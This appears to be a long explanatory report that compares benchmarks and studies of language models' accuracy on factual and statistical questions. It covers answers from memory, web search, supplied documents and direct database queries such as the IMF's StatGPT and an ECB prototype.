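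Mallen and colleagues therefore built a system that retrieved text only for subjects below a certain level of popularity. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write its own background text for some questions, reached 46.5 percent accuracy, about 5 points more than any single method.

Retrieval has become much more useful since then. GPT-3 got one paragraph from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, whereas current systems can search several times. With PopQA's values of f and b, GPT-5.4 would have lost about a point on the changing facts instead of gaining 21.5. All 13 models in that test improved overall. The only drop on any of the three question sets was a single question, which took Qwen3-8B from 3.2 percent to zero on one set.

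Bad search results can still greatly reduce accuracy. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the right answer from a search index but left in misleading ones. Six models averaged 26.1 percent accuracy without tools and 6.2 percent with this index. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 percent. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that failed searches lead agents away from answers they already had. Some agents may also have declined to answer because they found no support, which a careful user might prefer to an unsupported guess. A real search engine would rarely be this unhelpful, so the experiment is a worst case.

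None of these newer tests sorts questions by fame, so they can't show directly whether search still lowers accuracy on famous subjects. Search has little room to help on those subjects, since the five models in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) answered 98.5 to 99.5 percent of questions on well-known material correctly without it. Fame may have become a less reliable guide to what a model knows. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that the effect of popularity on memory differed among GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout.

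### FACTS: separate tests of memory and search

Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark tests memory and search with different questions. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts:

- Parametric tests memory with 2,104 short questions and no tools.
- Search has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same web search tool, from Brave.
- Grounding supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for a long answer based on that document alone.
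- Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images. An answer has to include the essential facts and contradict none of them.

The overall score is the average of the four parts. Each part has a public and a private set of questions, and the data science platform Kaggle runs the tests. The table shows December 2025 results for the memory and search parts, in percent except for the last column.

| Model | Memory: correct | Memory: declined | Search: correct | Search: declined | Searches per question |
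|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 83.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 1.9 | 63.9 | 12.6 | 3.6 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 7.9 | 75.3 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 13.3 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 14.0 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 22.5 | 4.0 |

On March 25, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both parts, with 78.9 percent on memory and 85.6 percent on search, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The next day, The Aggregate Digest put Gemini 2.5 Pro first on memory with 63.2 percent, which is probably a mistake because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score was much higher. The GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models came out later.

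The search and memory parts use different kinds of questions, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the benefit of search. GPT-5 mini scored 52 points higher on the search part than on the memory part, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored less than 1 point higher.

Each memory question asks for a single fact, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Gemini 2.5 Pro first answered the questions with search, and the researchers kept only those for which it had found a supporting Wikipedia page. They then removed questions that at least one of five downloadable models could answer from memory, and human reviewers checked the rest. A good model with search should therefore be able to answer nearly all of them.

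Most of the search questions need several facts. One example in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years without naming the boxers. Google DeepMind removed all questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. For two of the four groups, it also selected questions that a Gemini model had failed to answer with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro's nearly equal scores are therefore for easy lookups from memory and hard ones with search.

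Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues report one paired result. On the largest group of search questions, which require two steps, Gemini models available at the time scored 30 percent without search and 38 percent with it. The team measured this before removing the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory. The gain of only 8 points shows that finding a page isn't enough when the model must first work out which person or thing the question is about.

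### Recent facts, rare facts and exact figures

Retrieval improves accuracy most clearly for facts from after a model's knowledge cutoff. On LiveBrowseComp, all 11 models scored under 2 percent from memory and 28 to 43 percent with search. With search, they scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, even though people using only web search solved about the same share of both sets (31 and 30 percent). The models probably did better on BrowseComp because its questions are older and they already knew some of the answers.

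Models also have plenty of room to improve on rare facts, but retrieval systems may have trouble finding the same facts that models fail to recall. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes this problem in dense retrievers, which turn texts into lists of numbers and look for the closest match. They do best on names that were common in their training data. *RPDR* (2026) gives the example of a rare name that includes "John", where the retriever may match the common first name and miss the part that identifies the person. Older keyword search often works better for such names.

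Retrieval should greatly improve accuracy on exact figures, since a published table contains the right digits even when the model remembers them only roughly. Claude Opus 4.7 came close to the correct value for at most 12 percent of the entries in French's lesser-known return series, so a perfect lookup would add at least 88 points. Actual retrieval may add less, and none of the paired tests reports exact figures separately. In LocalBench, even the set-ups with web search scored below 15.5 percent on numerical questions about US counties, so access to search doesn't guarantee a large improvement for this kind of statistic.

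*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) comes closer to testing published numbers, because the changing facts it covers include companies' quarterly revenue, with a tolerance of 1 percent. Search raised models' accuracy in checking claims about changing facts by 27 to 42 percentage points. This result combines revenue with people, sports and other subjects, so the gain for revenue alone could be quite different.

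### What distorts the measured gain

Some questions seem to require search but don't. MiniMax M2.5, for example, answered 44.5 percent of BrowseComp without tools. Because the model can answer these questions with or without search, they raise its score with search but reduce the measured gain. A search agent may also guess an answer from memory and use the web only to confirm it. On a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, more than half of the agents' queries contained key information that first appeared in the models' own reasoning.

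The choice of questions can bias the measured gain from retrieval in either direction. Removing questions that models answer from memory, as the FACTS team did, lowers the score without search and so raises the gain. Removing questions that models get right only with search lowers it. Questions that researchers write from web pages also favour retrieval, because at least one page certainly contains the answer, which may not be true of a user's question.

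Public answer keys, such as SimpleQA Verified's, are another problem because a search tool could find them. The score with search would then rise without the model being any better at finding facts. Comparing the gain from search on the public and private halves of FACTS would help show how large this effect is, but the published scores are averages of the two.

An outdated answer key can make search look less useful than it is. If a record changes hands after researchers write a question, a model that finds the new holder is marked wrong, while one that recalls the old holder is marked right. Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers behind apparent errors and found that many were wrong. In 76 percent of those cases, the true answer had changed since the key was written.

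Much of the accuracy gain from search can come from questions the model would otherwise decline to answer. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* found that models without search were only 19 to 39 percent accurate on questions outside their knowledge, largely because they often declined. With search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast reached 83 percent. Some of this improvement comes from replacing "I don't know" with a right answer, which is useful but different from correcting a false one. Suppose a model without search gets 20 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60. If it gets 80 right and 20 wrong with search, its accuracy rises by 60 points, but it gives as many wrong answers as before.

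*Retrieved but Not Read* avoids this by leaving out declined answers. In the example above, this would reduce the gain from 60 points to 30, because accuracy on attempted questions rises from 50 to 80 percent. But it also leaves out questions the model sensibly declined to answer from memory, where search may help most. Reporting correct, wrong and declined answers separately, with and without search, would solve the problem.

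Models with access to search also don't always use it. In *BlindToChange* (2026), GPT-5.4 didn't search on 58.5 percent of the questions in a category called "demises", and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't search on 56.5 percent. When Gemini did search, it got 80.5 percent right, about the same as the open models that searched more often. A test that only gives a model access to search therefore measures both whether the model decides to search and how much the results help. At high effort, GPT-5.4 searched on 97.5 percent of these questions and was the most accurate model in the category.

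### What retrieval costs

Each search takes time, and the model has to process the retrieved text as well as the question. In the PopQA experiments, adding a retrieved paragraph almost doubled the response time of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Retrieving text only for less popular subjects cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half.

Current systems do much more work per question. The models in the FACTS table averaged between three and five searches, and GPT-5.4 at high effort ran a median of 16 on the demise questions. *PaperAsk* (2025) tested models on finding and reading academic papers. Set-ups that allowed extensive searching and reasoning took three to five times as long as ordinary chat products and used much more computing power, but the paper doesn't give a price.

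More searching doesn't always produce better answers. On the search part of FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score and made 3.4 searches per question, while Grok 4 Fast made 4.7 and scored 67.3 percent.

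## Why do models still get statistics wrong when they can search or read the source?

Search raises accuracy on average, but it also adds steps that can go wrong. The model has to search for the figure, find a page that contains it, use the page's figure instead of the one it remembers, and copy the right number. If each step worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only 81 percent of the time. A model that fails at one step may still recall the right figure, but this is least likely for obscure statistics, which people most need to look up.

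### Deciding whether to search

Chatbots with web access often let the model decide whether a question needs a search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another language model rated the factuality of the answers out of 5. When a model chose to search, the researchers also collected an answer with search turned off.

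| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts not searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Search slightly lowered the factuality of Claude's answers, even though Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. It did make Claude's answers a little more complete. The other three models gained 0.5 to 0.7 points in factuality. The automatic ratings came within one point of human ratings in only 67 to 77 percent of cases, so Claude's small loss is weaker evidence than the other models' clear gains.

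Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search, because they scored highest on the prompts they answered from memory. But those prompts may have been easier. A better test would be to make the models search on the same prompts and check whether their answers improve.

Companies also give their models standing instructions on when to search. Amani and colleagues swapped these instructions between OpenAI models, using copies that people had extracted and published online. The choice of model affected how often it searched more than the instructions did. The older o4-mini searched for 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's, while GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 with its own and 169 with o4-mini's.

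Many of these everyday prompts may not have needed a source. With statistics, the danger is that a model answers from memory without searching because the question seems familiar, as GPT-5.4 did on more than half of the "demises" questions in BlindToChange. Users can largely avoid this by explicitly asking for a search.

Models can also search when it doesn't help. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that they overuse even tools that are relevant to the task. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. Those questions were about the future, rested on a false premise, or left out necessary information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

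Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but the rate at which models rightly declined unanswerable questions or asked for clarification fell by about 6 points. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose rate fell from 60.8 to 27.5 percent. The rates for the other eight models fell by an average of only 2.5 points.

The results for questions with missing information are more worrying, because the models handled only 28 percent of these correctly without search and 22 percent with it. Many questions about statistics have this problem. "What is the US unemployment rate?" leaves out the month and the definition, and a search will almost certainly find some number that fits. Xie and colleagues mostly used a search tool limited to Wikipedia, and their models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may ask for clarification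 more often.

### Finding the right page

A model usually rewrites the user's question as one or more short search queries. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, nearly 80 percent of prompts had more than 20 words, but almost all queries had fewer than 15. A query that short has just enough room for a measure, a period and a publisher, and if it leaves out "first estimate" or "quarter on quarter", the model may find a page about a different statistic. The platforms' search engines also favoured different websites, so the same question could lead to different sources.

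A search for one statistic may return several figures that look right. For US growth in the third quarter of 2026, it could return both BEA's first estimate and news stories with the revised one. The model has to notice the dates and work out which estimate the user wants. In the trial on UK growth in 1973, Nellis blamed most of the errors on search tools that picked old pages.

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. Researchers spent about eight months writing 254 questions, most of them on science, sport, entertainment and politics. The core set has 111 questions that several models, including GPT-4.1, failed on all 10 to 15 attempts.

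The table shows accuracy on all 254 questions, in percent. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models received only documents that supported the answer.

| Model | Without search | With search | Right document only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 63.8 | |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9 | 60.2 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 48.0 |
| o3-mini | 12.6 | 14.2 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 | 49.2 |

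When Pham and colleagues added Google results to DeepSeek-R1's prompt, its accuracy fell from 32.9 to 15.2 percent on facts that never change and from 24.3 to 9.9 percent on facts that change slowly. On fast-changing facts, which it seldom got right from memory, its accuracy rose slightly, from 6.2 to 7.8 percent. Another comparison in the same paper shows a smaller overall drop, from 19.3 to 15.4 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

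The models that gained the most could use ChatGPT's built-in search, whereas R1 received results that someone else had fetched. Pham and colleagues argue that training a model to search works better than pasting results into its prompt, but this comparison doesn't prove it, since GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than R1. The GPT-4.1 results are a fairer test because they compare the same model under both conditions. It gained 5.5 points with built-in search and lost 0.4 points with pasted results.

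The older models did slightly better when search results mixed right and wrong answers than when the results contained no answer at all. OpenAI's o3 scored 34.7 percent on questions with conflicting results and 30.0 percent on those with unhelpful results. With so few questions, this difference could easily be due to chance.

People also found the questions hard. Five researchers who had not written the questions tried 50 of them, with up to 15 minutes for each and unlimited use of Google. They averaged 38.8 percent, and the best scored 64 percent. When they received five pages, one of which contained the right answer, the average rose to 50.4 percent. The best model in that comparison, o3, scored 28 percent.

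GPT-5 scored 63.8 percent, so newer models seem to handle messy search results much better. But Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions, so it may have seen them in training or found them online. In the later test by Hu and colleagues, which included SealQA questions, GPT-5.4 with search still missed about three in ten questions overall.

### When the page doesn't contain the answer

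A page can be about the right subject without containing the figure the user wants. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. Two of the researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), use the example in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* of a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A text that names CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what causes the error is relevant but insufficient.

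By the same standard, a table of annual growth rates is insufficient for a question about the first quarter of 1973. But a text can be sufficient and still wrong, because the definition requires only that it provide a plausible answer. An old GDP release would count as sufficient even if its figures had since been revised, so checking for sufficiency can't detect outdated releases.

Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer less often when they were given a text. The table shows the share of questions each model declined.

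| Model | Without retrieved text, % | With retrieved text, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 18.6 |

Part of this drop is desirable, because the text often let the models answer correctly. But they also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1 percent wrongly with insufficient text. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by the text, because the second figure covers only questions whose retrieved text was insufficient, and those may have been harder.

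Joren and colleagues suggest that any text on the subject may make a model more confident. A model could easily take a number from a related table, since the number would have the right units and a plausible size. None of the three question sets consists mainly of statistics, so the experiment doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

If models declined to answer whenever the text was insufficient, they would avoid some errors but also lose right answers. The leading models were right on 35 to 62 percent of the questions with insufficient text, sometimes because they could already recall the answer and sometimes because the text filled one gap in what they could recall. Joren and colleagues combined a check for sufficiency with the model's confidence. For the same share of questions answered, this improved accuracy by up to about 10 percent over using confidence alone, although it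 made no difference on some question sets.

Google has since built such a check into a commercial product that searches repeatedly before it answers. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* reports up to 34 percent higher accuracy than standard retrieval. That figure is for the whole system, so the check may account for only part of the gain.

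Newer models such as Gemini 4 Argon decline to answer questions from memory much more often than older ones. The AA-Omniscience test gives models nothing to read, so it doesn't show whether they would also decline after reading a page that almost answers the question.

### When memory and the page disagree

A model with the right page in its prompt could still give a wrong figure from memory. It could also replace a correct memory with a wrong figure from the page. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both errors in *ClashEval*, using 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They asked each question first without a document and then with one. They altered the answer in some of the documents, for instance by multiplying a number by anything from 0.1 to 10.

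The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model followed the document and the percentage in which it kept its own answer. In the remaining cases, the model gave an answer that matched neither.

| Model | Memory right, document wrong: followed document | Memory right, document wrong: kept memory | Memory wrong, document right: followed document | Memory wrong, document right: kept memory |
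|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31 | 59 | 90 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40 | 44 | 88 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49 | 39 | 86 | 7 |
| Llama 3 | 53 | 21 | 79 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 33 | 90 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63 | 24 | 84 | 6 |

The models rarely kept a wrong answer from memory when the document was right. They much more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one from the document, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did this more than 60 percent of the time.

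The models were more likely to accept an altered value in a document if it was close to their own answer. In one example, GPT-4o recalled a maximum daily dose of 20 milligrams for the drug olanzapine, when the correct figure was 30. It accepted a document that gave 45, but kept its answer of 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. Models were also more likely to follow the document when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer.

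Both patterns are a problem for statistics. An outdated growth rate or the figure for a neighbouring quarter usually differs only a little from the right one, and a model may have only a vague memory of either. Wu and colleagues changed numbers by at least 20 percent, but many revisions are smaller. A model's memory is therefore unlikely to stop it from repeating a figure from an old edition.

Newer models also tend to follow the document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote a sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film, for each of 450 questions from PopQA. In one setup, the model read this sentence directly before the question. In the other, the model first answered from memory and was then shown the sentence as a new source that disagreed.

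| Model | Followed the false sentence when shown it at once, % | Followed it after answering from memory, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 |

These rates are higher than GPT-4o's 61 percent in ClashEval, but they don't show that models have become more likely to accept false information. The ClashEval figure covers only questions the model had answered correctly from memory, while Jeripity Venkata included obscure questions the model may not have been able to answer from memory. The false answers he supplied were also plausible names, whereas some of the ClashEval alterations were absurd.

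After answering from memory, the models were more likely to keep their answers about well-known subjects than about obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick gave up its answer for 85 percent of the least popular subjects but only 54 percent of the most popular ones. Models almost always followed the false sentence when told to rely only on the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it in 6 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model.

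Someone who has the statistical release should therefore supply it before asking for a figure, and tell the model to use only that document. If the model has already given a figure from memory, starting a new conversation should make it more likely to use the release.

A model's memory of a revised statistic may be harder to override with new text than its memory of who directed a film. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), Jeripity Venkata describes DynamicQA, a set of questions that separates fixed facts from those that change or are in dispute. He reports that the DynamicQA researchers found that whether a fact changes over time predicted a model's resistance to new text better than the fact's popularity did. In his own experiment, he found no link between resistance and how often people had edited a subject's database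 entry, but his questions were mostly about creative works, whose facts seldom change. Neither experiment tested revised economic figures.

*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) cites studies in which large models sometimes rejected evidence that contradicted their memory. The results depend so much on the wording and order of the material that no single rate describes how often this happens.

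A link beside a figure doesn't prove that the model took the figure from that page. Amani and colleagues found that some claims in chatbots' answers came from search results that the answer didn't cite. Claims with no support in the search results, which probably came from memory, were often inaccurate.

### Copying the right cell

Even a model that has the right page and relies on it can give the wrong number. On SealQA, GPT-4.1 answered fewer than half of the questions correctly when it received only documents that supported the answer. Many of those questions require counting, calculation or reading a chart. Copying a growth rate from a table should be easier, but the model still has to match the country, year and measure.

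The IMF tested this kind of task in *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the same prompt 25 times to ask ChatGPT for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, in a file that a spreadsheet can open. They told it to take the data from the latest *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's regular report on the world economy. The blog Conversable Economist gives the results.

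| Set-up | Times asked | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 10 | 34 |
| Separate conversations | 10 | 17 |
| Same conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14 |

"Correct" can't refer to whole tables, because ten tables could only produce multiples of 10 percent, and five tables multiples of 20. The percentages could be shares of cells, since each table has 56, covering seven countries over eight years. They could also be shares of rows, if a country counted as correct only when all eight of its figures were right. For example, 24 of 70 rows is 34 percent, 12 of 70 is 17 percent and 5 of 35 is 14 percent.

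The reported percentages are probably shares of individual figures rather than whole rows, so ChatGPT got about two-thirds of the figures wrong at best and six-sevenths at worst. If 34 percent of the rows were correct and errors were independent, about 87 percent of the individual figures would be right. But Kroese (2025), the IMF's chief statistician, writes in *Instilling Trust through Statistics* that most of the numbers leading models gave for this request were "close but incorrect". He seems to be describing the same test or a very similar one.

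It is unclear which model ChatGPT was running and whether it searched the web in the first two set-ups. Kroese's article appeared in December 2025, so if he was describing the same test, the model was no newer than that. Without search, the model could not have had the latest issue's figures if that issue came out after its knowledge cutoff. It might then have given figures from an earlier issue, which would explain why so many were close. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly mixed editions in its figures for US growth.

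The required precision could also affect the score. In his earlier slides, Tebrake gives the IMF's debt figures to three decimal places. If the test required the same precision for growth, a correctly rounded 2.8 percent would count as wrong.

ChatGPT scored lowest with the publication loaded, which is the most surprising result but also the least certain, because all five answers came from one conversation. A model can see its earlier answers in the same conversation and may repeat their mistakes, so five answers may be little better evidence than one. The same problem affects the score of 34 percent. The test shows that having the source did not ensure correct figures, but it can't establish that loading the publication made ChatGPT less accurate.

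One possible reason is that the publication is long and contains many similar tables. A chatbot may give the model only extracts, which may not include the right table. Even if the model gets the whole file, other material can distract it. In another part of SealQA, Pham and colleagues hid one useful document among others that looked relevant but didn't help. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0 percent with 12 distracting documents to 3.9 percent with 30. The accuracy of the newer GPT-4.1 mini fell only from 32.7 to 29.5 percent, so newer models may handle long publications better.

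Current models may do much better on the IMF's request, but we can't tell how much better from the IMF's results. The test would be easy to repeat, but whoever runs it would need to record the model, whether it searched, which edition it used and how many decimal places counted.

### Why one good cell isn't enough

Tables are hard to get entirely right because a single wrong cell is an error in the table. If a model gets each cell right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that it gets every cell of a 56-cell table right is p⁵⁶.

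| Accuracy per cell, % | Average number of wrong cells | Chance that the whole table is right, % |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| 95 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 99 | 0.6 | 57 |
| 99.9 | 0.06 | 95 |

A model that is 99 percent accurate on single figures would therefore produce a flawed table 43 percent of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, for example when a model reads the wrong column or uses an old edition. At the same accuracy per cell, clustering would leave more tables entirely correct, but the flawed ones would contain more errors on average.

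Spot checks work well only when there are many errors. If one cell in 56 is wrong, someone who checks five cells at random has a 9 percent chance of finding it. If half the cells are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is about 97 percent. Checking a few figures would have found an error in most of the tables in the IMF test, but it would usually miss the single error that a better model might make.

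### Specific institutions and code

Models also make many errors when asked for public data about specific institutions. In *How Well Do LLMs Handle Public Data Questions?* (2026), Erika Tyagi, Kristin Blagg and Emily Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, a US research organization, asked three models 100 questions about education and workforce data. They found critical errors in 17 percent of answers to general questions, 58 percent of answers about specific institutions and 79 percent of answers to tasks involving code.

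The general questions were about, for example, what a term means or broadly where to find data. Giving Compass says models struggled to find specific data, such as enrolment at a particular school or the earnings of a program's graduates. A model is unlikely to recall such obscure facts, and a search may also miss them if the website shows a figure only after the user chooses a school and a year from menus.

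It is unclear whether the three models had web search turned on. The 58 percent could therefore reflect poor recall, failed searches or both, and it can't be compared with the gains from search in other tests. The difference between general and specific questions still suggests that explaining a dataset well doesn't mean a model can supply a figure from it.

Running code can make models more accurate when they work with data, despite the high error rate on code tasks. In *Trusting your LLM*, Dotter and Shao (2026) tested models on complex statistical data for the research company Mathematica. The models were substantially more accurate when they ran code than when they relied on reasoning alone, which produced large errors. A program can select a row and calculate a growth rate exactly, whereas a model that writes out the result itself can get any digit wrong. But the program will still give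 a wrong answer if the model chooses the wrong file, column or year, and Dotter and Shao found that clear descriptions of the data were critical to reliable results.

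## Does querying the statistical database directly solve the problem?

When a chatbot queries a database, the language model only has to write the query, and ordinary software can put the published values in a table. This should prevent many of the mistakes ChatGPT made in the IMF's test. But the model still has to request the right series, or the answer will be wrong even if the figures match the database exactly.

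### From a sentence to 56 figures

Many official databases use SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), a standard from the early 2000s that lets organizations such as the IMF, the World Bank and the OECD label and exchange data in the same way.

Each series has a key made up of codes. *Supporting users in seeking data on the ECB data portal* (Petracca, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ICP.M.DE.N.000000.4.ANR, the European Central Bank's key for inflation in Germany. M stands for monthly, DE for Germany and ANR for the annual rate of change. Changing DE to IT returns Italian inflation. A single wrong code can therefore return a real, published figure for something else.

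StatGPT, the chatbot from the IMF and EPAM, handles a request in six steps, according to its developer notes, *CLAUDE.md*. The table illustrates them with a request for real GDP growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025.

| Step | Result for this request |
|---|---|
| Standardize the wording | Annual growth of real GDP, G7 countries, 2018 to 2025 |
| Pick out places and periods | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US; eight years |
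| Select the indicator | GDP at constant prices, percentage change (code NGDP_RPCH) |
| Select the dataset | The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* |
| Check availability | Whether the dataset has a value for each country and year |
| Run the query | 7 × 8 = 56 values |

A StatGPT demonstration in Tebrake's May 2025 slides shows 2024 growth of 2.8 percent for the United States, 1.3 for Canada, 1.1 for France and the UK, 0.7 for Italy, 0.3 for Japan and 0.0 for Germany. The slides use the October 2024 edition of the *World Economic Outlook* elsewhere. If these growth rates also come from that edition, they are forecasts, because 2024 had not ended when it was published. Someone who wanted the latest estimates would have to query a later edition.

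A query fills all 56 cells using one indicator, so the table is likely to be either entirely right or wrong almost everywhere, unlike a table in which the model writes each number itself. Checking two or three cells against the source should reveal a wrong indicator, but is less likely to reveal an outdated edition, which may differ in only a few cells.

### What the IMF claims for StatGPT

Tebrake and colleagues claim that StatGPT retrieves the exact published figures "every time". This is plausible for the last step, since a database returns whatever it holds under the codes in the query, but that doesn't mean StatGPT always chooses the right codes.

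Errors can still enter when the system presents the figures to the user. Nellis and Furness describe a design in which a language model receives the database's reply and writes the answer. The model can miscopy any figures it retypes. StatGPT's portal, which opened as a public preview in June 2026, also displays the data in a separate table. According to StatGPT's *GTDC Portal User Guide*, users can see the source and the processing steps, and can change the country, indicator or period.

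According to EPAM's *StatGPT SDMX Proxy*, StatGPT can query databases from the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements and others. It can also search the web and IMF publications. Answers that rely on those searches can have the same errors as answers from any other web search.

EPAM says more than 100 people from statistical organizations evaluated StatGPT 2.0 on eight public datasets, but the number of testers doesn't show how often the system selected the right series. Nellis and Furness had seen only demonstrations when they wrote their report for the Market Research Society in July 2025. They called the approach sound in principle but wanted to test it on UK data. The best measurements of how well a model selects series come from other systems.

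### The right series, or one like it

Petracca and colleagues built a prototype chatbot for the ECB's data portal. It rewrites the user's question in standard terms, so that "last year" becomes 2024, and splits a question about two countries into two. It then looks for the closest match among descriptions of the 1,000 most popular series. If another language model rates the answer as poor, the prototype searches about 300,000 series instead. Once it has a series, it fills in a fixed query template with the series key and the dates.

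The researchers tested it on 525 questions based on search logs and requests to the ECB's hotline. Experts chose the right series for each. About 80 questions were off-topic, and the table covers the rest.

| | Ranked first, % | In the top five, % |
|---|---|---|
| Right dataset | 82 | 86 |
| Right series | 55 | 79 |

Whenever the prototype found the right series, it fetched the right values, which supports the claim that a query returns exact figures. But it ranked a wrong series first for 45 percent of the questions it should have been able to answer. Some of those series may have been useful enough for the user, since only the experts' choice counted as correct in the test.

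The prototype shows other likely series below its answer, which helps users who can tell them apart. A longer list would hardly help, because when the right series was missing from the top five, it was nearly always missing from the top 100 too, as happened for about 90 questions. The prototype did better on questions that asked for a particular value, with the right series in the top five for 88 percent of them.

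The share of users' questions that a system answers correctly is at most the share the database can answer multiplied by the share of those for which the system selects the right series. If a database covers 80 percent of questions and the system selects the right series for 55 percent of those, like the ECB's prototype, it answers only 44 percent of all questions correctly, even if no query fails.

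### Newer models on Dutch statistics

The ECB's test dates from early 2025 or before, but newer models also have trouble selecting data. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models could query data from Statistics Netherlands using SQL, the most common database language. The benchmark, LOCuST, has 308 English test questions and a catalogue of 1,030 English tables, as well as a similar Dutch set. The columns and values are mostly codes, whose meaning the models had to get from accompanying descriptions.

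In one version of the test, the models received the right tables, and in the other, a separate search program picked five tables for each question. The "selection" score compares the measures and codes in the model's query with those in the correct query, and the "numbers" score compares the figures that the two queries return. Both are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect and the score falls if the model leaves something out or adds something wrong. The table shows the English results.

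| Model | Selection, right tables given | Selection, tables from search | Numbers, right tables given | Numbers, tables from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A model can get a high selection score and still return the wrong figure. Suppose the right query needs one measure and three codes, for the sector, region and year. A model that gets everything right except the year scores 0.75, but its figure is for the wrong year. When the models had the right tables, they selected exactly the right data for between 31 percent (Llama) and 70 percent (GPT 6) of questions.

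On LOCuST's stricter score, no model got more than 16 percent of answers fully right, even with the right tables. This greatly understates the models' accuracy, because much of the shortfall comes from formatting. When asked how much electricity the culture, sports and recreation sector in Amstelveen received in 2010, GPT 6 returned only the correct value and scored zero, because the expected output also had columns for the region, period and sector. Depending on the model and language, between 17 and 53 percent of answers contained exactly the right data and values but failed in this way. Counting them as correct would raise the best result to roughly 60 to 70 percent.

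The scores with searched tables are lower partly because the search program found all the necessary tables for only 65 percent of the English questions. Even a perfect model would have failed on many of the other questions. An agent that could search the catalogue several times might do better.

Simple lookups, such as the G7 request, are also easier than the average LOCuST question. On 83 such questions in English, GPT 6 wrote no invalid queries and never applied the wrong calculation. Its errors came from choosing the wrong tables, measures or codes. Questions that combined several tables were much harder for all four models.

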